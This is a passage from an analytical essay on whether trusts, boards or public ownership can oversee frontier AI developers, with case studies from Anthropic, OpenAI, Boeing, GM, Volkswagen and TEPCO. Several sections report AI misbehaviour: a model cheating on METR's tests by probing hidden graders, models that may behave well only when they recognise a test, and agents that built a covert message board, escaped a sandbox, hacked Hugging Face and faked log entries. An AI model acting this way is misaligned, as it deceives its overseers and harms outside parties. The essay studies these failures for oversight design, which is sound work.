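The trust has also had trouble keeping its seats filled. Of its five original trustees, Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with his job at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Christiano, now at OpenAI's Foundation, left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. That left three trustees until June 2025, while Anthropic grew into one of the world's leading developers. The newest trustee is the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn,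 2026) reported his appointment a month before the listing. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees have chosen their successors since then.

The trust has loosened one of the usual checks on Anthropic's management. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a controlled company under the rules of Nasdaq, where it listed, and so does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard of Hong Kong.

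Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 as an experiment, and let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) reported on a Harvard Law School paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, with this provision as the key difference. That preference makes sense for an investor, because shareholders could change a badly run trust. But the provision is a weakness for anyone relying on the trust to hold back a profitable model, since the people who lose money from the delay could end the arrangement. The listing shifted power towards insiders, since the founders and employees together may now be able to overrule the trust.

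### The pledge to pause

The clearest test of the trust came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models will need. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if it paused while others carried on, the developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace". The essayist vizierprime quotes this passage and calls it an escape clause.

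The previous version of the policy said the board would approve changes in consultation with the trust. So the board had to consult the trustees, but they could not veto a change. They could have threatened to replace the directors they had elected. There is no public sign that they did, and it isn't known whether they objected in private.

Their silence does not prove that they neglected the mission, because the company's argument was itself about safety. If a pause by one careful developer only hands the lead to careless ones, a trustee who cared only about humanity's long-term benefit could vote to drop the pledge. But the argument also suits shareholders, since it would justify almost any release by a company that considers itself more careful than its competitors, as Anthropic does. A mission stated in general terms cannot settle the matter, because both sides can appeal to it. An owner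 who wanted the pledge to survive would have had to write the duty to pause into the charter, where the directors could not have removed it on their own.

Later that year, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model without owning any shares in the company. Officials worried that users could get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic dismissed the concern, and the government imposed export controls (restrictions on supplying a product abroad) that kept one of the company's main products off the market while it prepared its listing, Semafor reported. Company staff went to Washington within days to resolve the problem. Whether or not the government was right about the model, the episode shows that an outside authority with legal force could withdraw a model against the company's wishes, which the trust has not publicly done.

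When Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that it would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test comes when the public benefit is costly. The promise also came from Amodei, not from the trust.

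### DeepMind and Meta

DeepMind's founders had safety concerns but no shares they could use to act on them. When Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, for a reported £400 million, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board. The Economist later reported that an agreement signed before the sale would have put any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built under the control of such a board. Google never published the names of the board's members.

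For years afterwards, DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered a nonprofit legal structure, reasoning that no single company should control technology so powerful. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's management told staff that spring. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the laboratory's work instead.

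The founders had little to bargain with. DeepMind lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and according to its 2019 accounts, its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. An independent DeepMind would have needed someone else to pay for its computers. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge of the combined group. He probably has more influence over Google's models now than he would have had from outside, but he is an employee, and Google can overrule him.

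Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta's shares but casts roughly three fifths of the votes. He is also chairman and chief executive, and can delay a model on his own authority. In September 2026 he said that Meta had held back its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He did not need the agreement of a trust, a committee or a majority of outside shareholders, and the staff had nobody else to appeal to.

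Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta also lets him ignore shareholders who raise safety problems, as Meta did for years over children's safety. He can act quickly because he runs the company himself. A public fund would be slower, because its commissioners would need directors and a chief executive to carry out their wishes, and any of them could delay, misunderstand or refuse.

### Money and staff

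In 2023, the board had the power to dismiss OpenAI's executives, but the company depended on Microsoft for computing and on its staff for expertise. A public fund would have to win over a developer's computing supplier and staff, or be able to do without them.

Public ownership may not help a developer raise money. Under the Sanders bill, the fund would receive its shares as a tax and provide no cash, while a developer such as Anthropic has enormous computing bills. The developer would also have to issue the fund one share for each share it sold to investors. If a developer worth $1.1 trillion, half owned by the fund, raised $80 billion from new investors at a fair price, the fund's stake would grow from $550 billion to $590 billion, and the existing private owners' stake would shrink from $550 billion to $510 billion. Those owners would lose $40 billion, so they would rather borrow or do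 without. A fund that wanted a safe developer to stay at the frontier would have to invest its own capital.

Private investors have shown that they will finance a company whose board they cannot choose. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the shares opened 34 percent above the offer price. It did so despite warning buyers in its prospectus that the interests of the trust and the founders might differ from theirs, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports. Investors may think a safety mission is good for business, or they may expect the trust to leave management alone. In the second case, the first expensive veto would make it much harder to raise more money. Jesse Fried, who wrote the Harvard paper, told Fortune before the listing that he would not be surprised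 to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to list at a reasonable price. Anthropic's success weakens OpenAI's case for that request, at least until an owner with a safety mission has cost its investors money.

Staff are harder to replace than investors. At OpenAI in 2023 they could move together to Microsoft, which had already offered to take them. Once a company is listed, employees who own shares can see each morning what a delay has cost them. But they can also sell and leave without needing the company to survive, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 needed a particular deal to go through. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10 percent of their shares from the first day of trading, and that most other holdings stay locked up for as long as 180 days. From the middle of 2027, resigning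 in protest will cost Anthropic's staff less money than it would have cost OpenAI's. They might use that freedom against an owner who holds back a model, or against managers who release one too early.

### Powers that nobody has used in public

The trust and OpenAI's safety committee have both existed for more than two years, and neither has publicly overruled management on a model. How much an outsider can infer from this depends on how managers behave. Suppose a diligent committee would block one in five proposed releases if managers ignored its views. It would then approve ten in a row only about 11 percent of the time ($0.8^{10}$), so ten releases without a veto would be fairly strong evidence that the committee was not diligent. But if managers learned what the committee would accept and dropped the worst proposals before submitting them, it might have to block only one in fifty. It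 would then approve ten in a row about 82 percent of the time ($0.98^{10}$), and an outsider could infer almost nothing from the lack of a veto.

A record of the committee's objections, including those that managers accepted before any vote, would distinguish the two cases. OpenAI has promised an annual public report on its mission, but the memorandum does not require that report to list the committee's interventions. A public fund that controlled a developer would face the same suspicion, with the added difficulty that voters would be asking whether their own representatives were paying attention. The fund could publish its objections after a delay, much as Norway's Council on Ethics used to publish its reasons once the Norwegian fund had sold the shares.

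### Whose mission is it?

The four directors who dismissed Altman had been chosen by earlier directors, and they explained the dismissal in one vague sentence. They had a legal right to act for humanity but no way to show that humanity supported them, while Altman had a letter with 700 signatures. Anthropic's trustees, who choose one another, would be in a similar position in a public fight with the founders, and Bilanz calls the trust opaque. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such consequential decisions was a gamble on their character.

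A commission that the President appointed and the Senate confirmed could claim to speak for the public, which might make it harder for staff and investors to defy. They might equally see it as the instrument of one party, and then engineers who had voted for the other party would have little respect for it despite its democratic origins. Either way, it would have to give its reasons quickly, because in 2023 the staff organised in three days.

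A public fund would also have to find directors who understand the models and have no stake in the result. Christiano has already served on the bodies overseeing both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the fund appointed three or four directors at each of five developers, it would need 15 to 20 people with similar knowledge, and most such people now work for the companies they would have to oversee.

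## Can owners and boards tell whether a model is safe?

Even a fund director who understood frontier models as well as their developers do would depend on those developers to learn what a particular model can do. To test whether a new model can break into computer networks, for example, the company's testers might build a practice network, let the model attack it a few hundred times, and count the successes. The count depends on choices that look minor, such as how long each attempt may last and which tools the model gets. If testers stop every attempt after an hour, they will miss a break-in that would take the model ten hours.

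The testers then condense hundreds of transcripts into an internal report of a few pages for the managers who decide on the release, and they may describe a success rate of 6 percent as "limited ability". The managers compare the findings with the danger thresholds in the company's safety policy, so they can overlook a finding that no threshold covers, however strange it looked to the tester who saw it.

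When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests and their main results. Lawyers and press officers edit the card, often with good reason, since some details would help an attacker or a competitor. The company may never write a card for a model that it uses only internally. Directors can read the published card, and they also receive a board paper, management's briefing for their meeting, which may give safety a page or two. A test result of 6 percent may appear there only as an amber dot on a chart.

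No director could read all the material, so somebody has to shorten it. But the people who choose what to leave out often want the model released.

### What OpenAI's directors learned from Twitter

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that OpenAI's board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

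Keach Hagey gives a more specific account in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The independent directors learned of the test from an employee who stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

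OpenAI disputes Toner's account. Altman said he significantly disagreed with her recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after his return, wrote in The Economist that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

Taylor and Summers may be right that ChatGPT's launch looked minor at the time. If so, executives decided what was too minor to tell the board, and they badly underestimated ChatGPT. Toner caught the discrepancy over the three approvals only because she knew which document to ask for.

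### Three answers from one test

Directors could read every company document and still not know how capable a model is. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

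METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
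|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The lowest figure, 11 hours, makes sense for a customer who wants honest work. A board worried about what the model might do against its developer's wishes has reason to look at the highest, because finding a flaw in a test also takes skill. A board paper that gave only the lowest figure would be accurate, but its readers would not know that another scoring rule produced a figure more than twenty times as large.

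METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside evaluator also had to rely on the company.

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment it was in. A model that recognises a test might behave well only for as long as the test lasts. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test exposes that tendency 90 percent of the time in models that do not recognise the test. Safe models always pass. If a fraction $r$ of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, the chance that a model which has passed is dangerous is

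$$\frac{0.1\,[1-0.9(1-r)]}{0.1\,[1-0.9(1-r)]+0.9}$$

The chance that a model is dangerous after passing is about 1 percent if no dangerous model recognises the test, and about 6 percent if half of them do. If they all do, it is 10 percent, the same as before the test. The board would see the same "passed" result in each case, and nobody can directly measure $r$, the share of dangerous models that recognise the test, because a dangerous model that hides its tendency perfectly looks just like a safe one.

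METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported the cheating, which suggested that it would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR added that no pre-release test could settle this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

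### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack?

On 26 June, the day METR published its evaluation, AI agents in a separate OpenAI test took over a server that supplied them with software. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model, not GPT-5.6 Sol, but what followed shows how little OpenAI's leaders knew about their own systems.

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. But in May, agents in training began using the server as an improvised message board to leave each other notes. Late that month an internal team saw an agent using the board, and also saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an alarm led on-call staff to the message board, and they advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

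The server crashed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use, and the next day staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took the server offline and closed the routes they knew about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling this response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Testing resumed on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

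OpenAI found out that its own agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face more than a week after it began. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 19 July another alarm prompted OpenAI to investigate its agents. It then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that the agents had collected. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and that OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same attack.

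A director who relied on the executives could not have known more than they did. The staff on call two weeks before the attack had the useful information, but it had not reached the incident leaders by 5 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The staff may have seen the 27 June alarm as another case of a model cheating on a test, which was common enough by then that METR had just written about it.

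### What the outside investigators could establish

OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

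OpenAI set the dates that the team could investigate and agreed to seven questions. The team could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation were adequate, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also could not query the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI supplied about 285 selected transcripts of the agents' work for the first two visits and nearly 1,200 more before the third. The team substantially revised its report after each return visit, so its account would have been poorer if it had stopped after the first two days.

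The records were not entirely reliable, because agents had faked some entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, showing one command when they had run another. The fakes the team found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The team also had far too much material for three people to read, so it gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The team said it could not rule out that the model had misled them.

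OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say that they took no payment and that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that it could not be called independent, because OpenAI could decline to invite critics back. The concern about incentives is fair, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI let the team publish so much that embarrassed it. An owner on the board would face less of this pressure, because managers cannot stop inviting a director.

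### What Delaware law asks of a board

Directors have a legal duty to try to find out about serious dangers. The leading cases on safety involve Boeing, which, like most frontier AI developers, is a Delaware company. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders led by public pension funds from New York and Colorado sued the directors for failing to oversee safety.

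In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between its development and its grounding. A former director had remarked that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. The judge, Zurn (2021), allowed the case to go ahead. She held that the shareholders had adequately alleged two separate failures: the board had no system for receiving reports of safety problems, and it disregarded a clear warning after the first crash.

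The judge had to take the allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling did not decide whether the directors were liable, and the parties settled before a trial. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to set up a board committee on aerospace safety and to have at least three directors with relevant expertise. The New York fund held about 1.2 million shares, roughly 0.2 percent of the company. A public fund can therefore force changes in safety oversight with a small stake, although in this case the changes came only after two crashes.

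A second case tested the new system after a panel blew off a Boeing aircraft in flight in January 2024 because of poor manufacturing. Other public pension funds sued, and Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the claims. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) notes that the board had also agreed to slow production to improve quality.

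The directors had known for years that workers sometimes signed off production steps incorrectly. Managers rated the risk "moderate" in 2022 and described their plans to fix it, then reported in 2023 that the plans had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn held that management was working on the problem, and that it was not a warning so clear that ignoring it would amount to bad faith. Delaware law requires directors to make an honest effort to receive safety information and to act on flagrant warnings. It doesn't require them to understand all of it or make the right decision about it, and even gross negligence is not enough to make them liable for poor oversight.

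The duty is also much weaker where no law applies. Zurn distinguished the risk of breaking the law, which directors may not knowingly accept, from business risk, which they may weigh for themselves. If no statute forbids releasing a model that can tell when it is being tested, a board that accepts the danger has probably made a business judgment. A new safety law can help owners learn more, because it turns a business risk into a legal risk that directors have to monitor.

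### Evaluators, auditors and safety cases

In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei proposed more permanent outside access in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for third-party evaluators to work inside the companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June might have questioned the advice to let the test continue, but only with a right to see security alarms as they came in and a way to reach someone who could stop the run.

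The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results. METR wants outside investigators to have broader powers, including running the models involved and studying the training data. The terms of an evaluation also matter. In METR's June evaluation, OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion that rested on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI did not use that right to change METR's conclusions, but a developer with more to hide might. A controlling owner could have the board appoint the evaluators, receive their reports directly and forbid managers to end the arrangement.

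The White House accord that six companies signed in September relies on auditors instead. It has no legal force, and each company hires its own auditor. An auditor normally visits periodically and checks what the company did against a standard. Financial auditors can compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules, but AI safety has no equivalent rules, so the result depends heavily on what the auditor is asked to check. Illinois's compulsory audits will check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

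A safety case would give the board more to work with. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for the July tests would have had to claim that the agents could not reach the internet. The internal team's observation in late May contradicted that claim, so a sensible rule would have required withdrawing the safety case until OpenAI fixed the problem. This helps staff recognise which odd events matter. The weakness is that the developer writes the argument, and readers have to know enough to notice what is missing.

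### A technical staff for the fund

Someone who works for the fund would have to read the safety cases and question the evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's fund, has roughly 700 employees and spent about 7 billion kroner in 2024, around eight times the institute's budget, but its employees manage investments and don't test AI models.

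Proper investigation is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, supplied free by OpenAI, in six days. At that rate, a similar team investigating one company every weekday for a year would use about $17 million, about a fifth of the British institute's budget.

The fund in the Sanders bill could afford this. One thousandth of its projected $350 billion annual payout would be $350 million, about four times what the institute spends. But the fund would have to compete with the developers for staff. Those staff would also need permission to use the models and read internal records, because a director with full access but no time to use it can learn little more than an outsider.

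### Owner or inspector?

A regulator with the legal power to demand documents and test models, as the European Commission has, can see most of what an owner sees. Lying to a federal inspector in the United States is a crime, whereas an executive who misleads directors mostly risks dismissal and a lawsuit. The regulator can also compare test results across developers, which makes an unusually optimistic report easier to spot.

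The owner's advantage is that it can change how information moves inside the company. Through the board, it can have the head of testing report to directors as well as to the chief executive, or require the original test results to accompany every summary. It can ask about a danger that no rule covers, or about a model that the company never plans to release. Delaware courts have generally let a shareholder see what its own nominee on the board sees, if everyone understood that the director would represent the shareholder. Fund staff could then help the director interpret the material, though they would have to keep it confidential.

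An owner may prefer not to know whether a model is safe. If a fund depends on a developer's profits, a worrying test result means it must either lose money or knowingly accept a risk to the public. A director who has read the result can no longer claim ignorance, so the fund's representatives may be content to see only the amber dot. An inspector whose salary doesn't depend on the company's profits has less reason to avoid the full result.

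An inspector would have learned of the 27 June alarm only if a rule required staff to report it or if the inspector had some reason to ask for the on-call log that week. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline was not yet in force, and it isn't clear that the state would have counted the alarm as a critical safety incident, since nobody had yet been harmed. Either an owner or OpenAI's own directors could have ordered staff months earlier to tell the board's safety committee within a day whenever an agent escaped its restrictions.

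## Have state-owned companies been safer than private ones?

Governments have owned power stations, mines, railways and carmakers for decades, so there is a record of how public owners treat dangerous businesses. Much of it is hard to interpret because governments often rescue companies that are already in trouble or provide services that private firms avoid. A poor safety record may therefore come from the business rather than its owner.

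### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) is the largest comparison, and covers public and private facilities in the United States that must obey the same air pollution and drinking water laws. Its Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants, 11 percent of them government-owned, and 1,009 hospitals, 18 percent of them government-owned, from 2000 to 2011. Its Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities that each serve at least 10,000 people, 89 percent of them government-owned, from 2010 to 2013.

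They used regression to estimate the effect of ownership while holding constant other recorded differences, including a facility's state, size and earlier violations, and poverty and unemployment in the surrounding county.

| Measure, per facility per year | Average | Extra at a public facility |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaking the air pollution rules | 11 percent | 1 percentage point |
| Chance of breaking them seriously, often persistently | 5 percent | 1 percentage point |
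| Health violations at water utilities | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Testing and reporting violations at water utilities | 0.69 | 0.18 |

Public facilities did worse on every measure, by about a tenth to just over a quarter of the average. The absolute gaps are small: a public water utility would commit one more health violation than a private one every 50 years, and one more testing or reporting violation every five or six years. The testing and reporting gap is probably the better guide to how owners behave, since a missed sample or late report is usually the management's fault, while a polluted river can cause a utility to break a health limit.

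Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap through politics. A private utility can usually recover the cost of new equipment from its customers, but the manager of a public utility has to persuade elected officials to raise prices. Regulators also have less power over public bodies. A fine takes money from the public the regulator serves, and nobody can credibly threaten to close a town's only water supply. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court over a dam that endangered a rare fish, then won an exemption from Congress.

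Regulators were about a fifth less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital for breaking the air rules than a private one. They were also 3 percentage points less likely to take formal action against a public water utility, but a gap at least that large would appear about 18 percent of the time if ownership made no difference.

The figures don't prove that public ownership causes violations, because owners weren't assigned at random. A public hospital, for example, may have an old building and be the only one willing to treat the poorest patients. When Konisky and Teodoro added every large air polluter to the analysis, public facilities still looked slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Local governments own 95 percent of the public water utilities and 87 percent of the public power plants, so the results apply mainly to towns that run their own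 services. The figures count recorded violations, which are at best a rough guide to the risk of a disaster.

The political explanation applies only partly to AI. A frontier AI developer sets its own prices, so it would not need a council vote to pay for more testing. Regulators might still hesitate to fine a company whose losses would fall on a public fund.

### The switch at General Motors

The US Treasury became the largest shareholder in General Motors in 2009, when it rescued the carmaker from bankruptcy. Its stake reached 60.8 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Treasury sells rest of GM stock, ends bailout with $10.5-billion loss* (2013). The Treasury started selling its shares in November 2010 and sold the last of them on 9 December 2013.

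In those years, millions of GM cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM began recalling them in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last GM shares. Jennings (2016) attributes at least 100 deaths to the switch and writes that GM took more than ten years to recall the cars.

Some GM engineers had known for years that the switch was weak. One of them approved a stronger version in 2006 without giving it a new part number, so colleagues who later compared old and new cars could not see what had changed. The Arizona Attorney General (2018) alleged in a lawsuit that the post-bankruptcy company knew of the defects from its first day. But a lawyer GM hired to investigate found that the information had not reached its top executives before the end of 2013. According to Reason's *Treasury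 Officials About GM's Deadly Cars*, Treasury officials said they had not known either, and no evidence has emerged that they did.

Other parts of the government knew more. In 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper who examined a fatal crash connected the switch to the airbags' failure to open. That year, staff at the federal car safety regulator proposed investigating the airbags, but the agency decided against it. In 2013, while the Treasury was still selling its GM shares, an official at the same regulator complained to GM about its slow responses, according to Fortune's *GM recall issues run long, deep and wide* (2014).

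The Treasury never tried to influence safety at GM. The government announced in 2009 that it would stay out of GM's daily business and vote only on matters such as the choice of directors. A spokesman later said the goal had been to help save the American car industry, according to a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News. The case therefore doesn't show whether an owner that asked about safety would have found the defect, but it does show how much the Treasury could have lost if finding it had lowered GM's share price. Michigan Public's *US Treasury reduced GM ownership to 18 percent since January* (2013) put the stake at 22 percent in December 2012. That was about 300 million shares, so each dollar off the share price would have cost the Treasury about $300 million. Geier's *Could GM be charged with murder?* (2014) reports that the Department of Transportation fined GM $35 million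 over the switch.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's opinion article *What the government knew or not* (2014) asks whether the government's ignorance was a case of "conflict of interest and willful blindness". There is no evidence that money influenced anyone, and officials can't hide a defect they have never heard of. But an official who had known about the defect would have had to choose between warning drivers and protecting the sale.

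### Volkswagen and its home state

The German state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of Volkswagen's shareholder votes and two seats on its supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the company's managers. A special law also let the state block major decisions. While it held these powers, Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel vehicles with software that detected official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during a test.

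University researchers in the United States measured the emissions on the road and published the results in 2014, and American regulators pressed the company until it confessed in September 2015. Olaf Lies, the state's economy minister and a board member, said the board learned of the problem only just before the media did (Fortune, 2015). Stephan Weil, the state's premier, who held the other seat, said the state's representatives were "completely surprised" (Associated Press, carried by Fox News).

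Only Ferdinand Piëch, a former chairman of the board, is reported to have contradicted Weil's account, by telling prosecutors that he had warned Weil and other directors in February 2015. Weil denied it, and Piëch would not confirm the claim in public. Even if Piëch was right, Lower Saxony learned of the software years after engineers had installed it.

The European Commission also had reason to be suspicious. DW's *Dobrindt faces grilling over VW emissions* reports an expert's testimony that Commission tests a decade earlier had found a gap between laboratory and road emissions in several carmakers' vehicles. The Commission had no shares in Volkswagen to protect, and it didn't expose the software either.

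Once the scandal broke, Weil behaved partly as a demanding owner. He gave the company three months to provide a full account and criticised it for confessing so late. But he also sent a draft of his speech to the state parliament on the scandal to Volkswagen's chief lobbyist and lawyers for checking, as his office confirmed, according to DW's *Weil says VW vetted Dieselgate speech* (2017). An employee told a newspaper that the company "rewrote and watered down" the speech, but Weil rejected the claim as groundless, according to The Star's *German state premier on defensive over close ties with VW* (2017).

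There is an innocent reason to have a company's lawyers read such a speech. As a board member, Weil owed a duty to Volkswagen, which faced enormous claims in American courts. But as premier, he also owed the parliament a frank account. Volkswagen employed tens of thousands of Lower Saxony's residents, and those jobs mattered more to the state than its dividends. A state that owns shares mainly to protect jobs has little reason to look for a fraud whose discovery might destroy them.

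### TEPCO under state control

Japan's government went further than the American or German owners. In July 2012, sixteen months after the meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, it acquired just over half the voting rights in the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). A senior official from the economy ministry joined the board. The company also set up an outside panel on nuclear reform led by Dale Klein, a former head of the US nuclear regulator.

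A year later, Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority said it strongly suspected that radioactive water from the plant was leaking into the sea. TEPCO admitted the leak that month, the day after a national election. Klein told TEPCO's president that the company's handling of the leak suggested it did not know what it was doing.

TEPCO waited two months in 2011 to say that its reactors had melted down, and afterward claimed that it had no definition of a meltdown to go by. It emerged in 2016 that its emergency manual contained one, and that the company could have declared a meltdown within days. By then the state had controlled TEPCO for three and a half years without finding this out. The manual surfaced while TEPCO was answering questions from Niigata, a prefecture whose agreement it needed to restart another nuclear plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. A state-owned company can hide a fault from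 its shareholder for a long time, as Britain's Post Office did with errors in the accounting software behind its prosecutions of branch managers.

In 2021, the regulator found that intruder alarms at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had been out of order for long periods. A worker had also used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. The regulator barred TEPCO from operating the plant until December 2023. TEPCO's recovery plan relied on profits from the plant to help pay for compensation and the clean-up at Fukushima, so the ban hurt the state as TEPCO's owner and gave it good reason to want the plant running. The regulator had no share in the profits, so it was freer to keep the plant shut.

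### Coal mines in China

The strongest evidence that state-owned companies have been safer comes from Chinese coal mining. According to the record of a 2004 U.S. congressional hearing, more than 6,000 miners died in 2003. The central government had some control over safety standards in large state mines, but almost none over the small private mines where most of the fatal accidents happened. In official statistics from that period, deaths per tonne of coal were much lower in the large state mines than in mines run by townships and villages.

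The small mines also had less machinery and worse-trained workers than the state mines, and their owners had little security. The Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry* notes that Beijing let private investors into the industry when it needed coal, then ordered many small mines to close in 1998 when it had too much. An owner who may lose a mine next year has little reason to pay for ventilation that should last twenty years. Part of the safety gap may therefore reflect how the state treated private owners rather than how well it ran its own mines.

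Nie and Zhao (2015), in *Financial Leverage and Employee Death*, examined debt as another cause. They matched accident reports to company accounts for 2001 to 2006, covering 22,076 yearly records and 2,814 deaths. Companies with more debt relative to their assets spent less on safety and had more deaths, even after accounting for growth and poor management. Nie and Zhao also point out that the government held down coal prices to help power companies, which left state mines with little profit to spend on safety. The state-owned Huangling group owed more than its assets were worth in 2004, and 25 of its miners died that year. Even later, about a third of the safety equipment at major state mines was obsolete, according to an official quoted by China Labour Bulletin.

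Stiffer penalties seem to have reduced accidents quickly. From 2005, provinces raised the total fine from about $18,750 to $125,000, and compensation for each death from about $10,000 to $25,000. Accidents in Nie and Zhao's data fell from more than 350 a year to 84 in 2006. They think the higher costs were probably a main reason, but one year is weak evidence. They also cite research that found more workplace deaths at companies whose executives had political connections. Close ties to the state could therefore be dangerous even where state ownership was associated with fewer deaths.

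The debt result matters for any fund that expects large payouts. A developer that must pay its public owner tens of billions of dollars a year has less left for safety staff and testing, unless the owner protects its safety budget.

### What happened after privatisation

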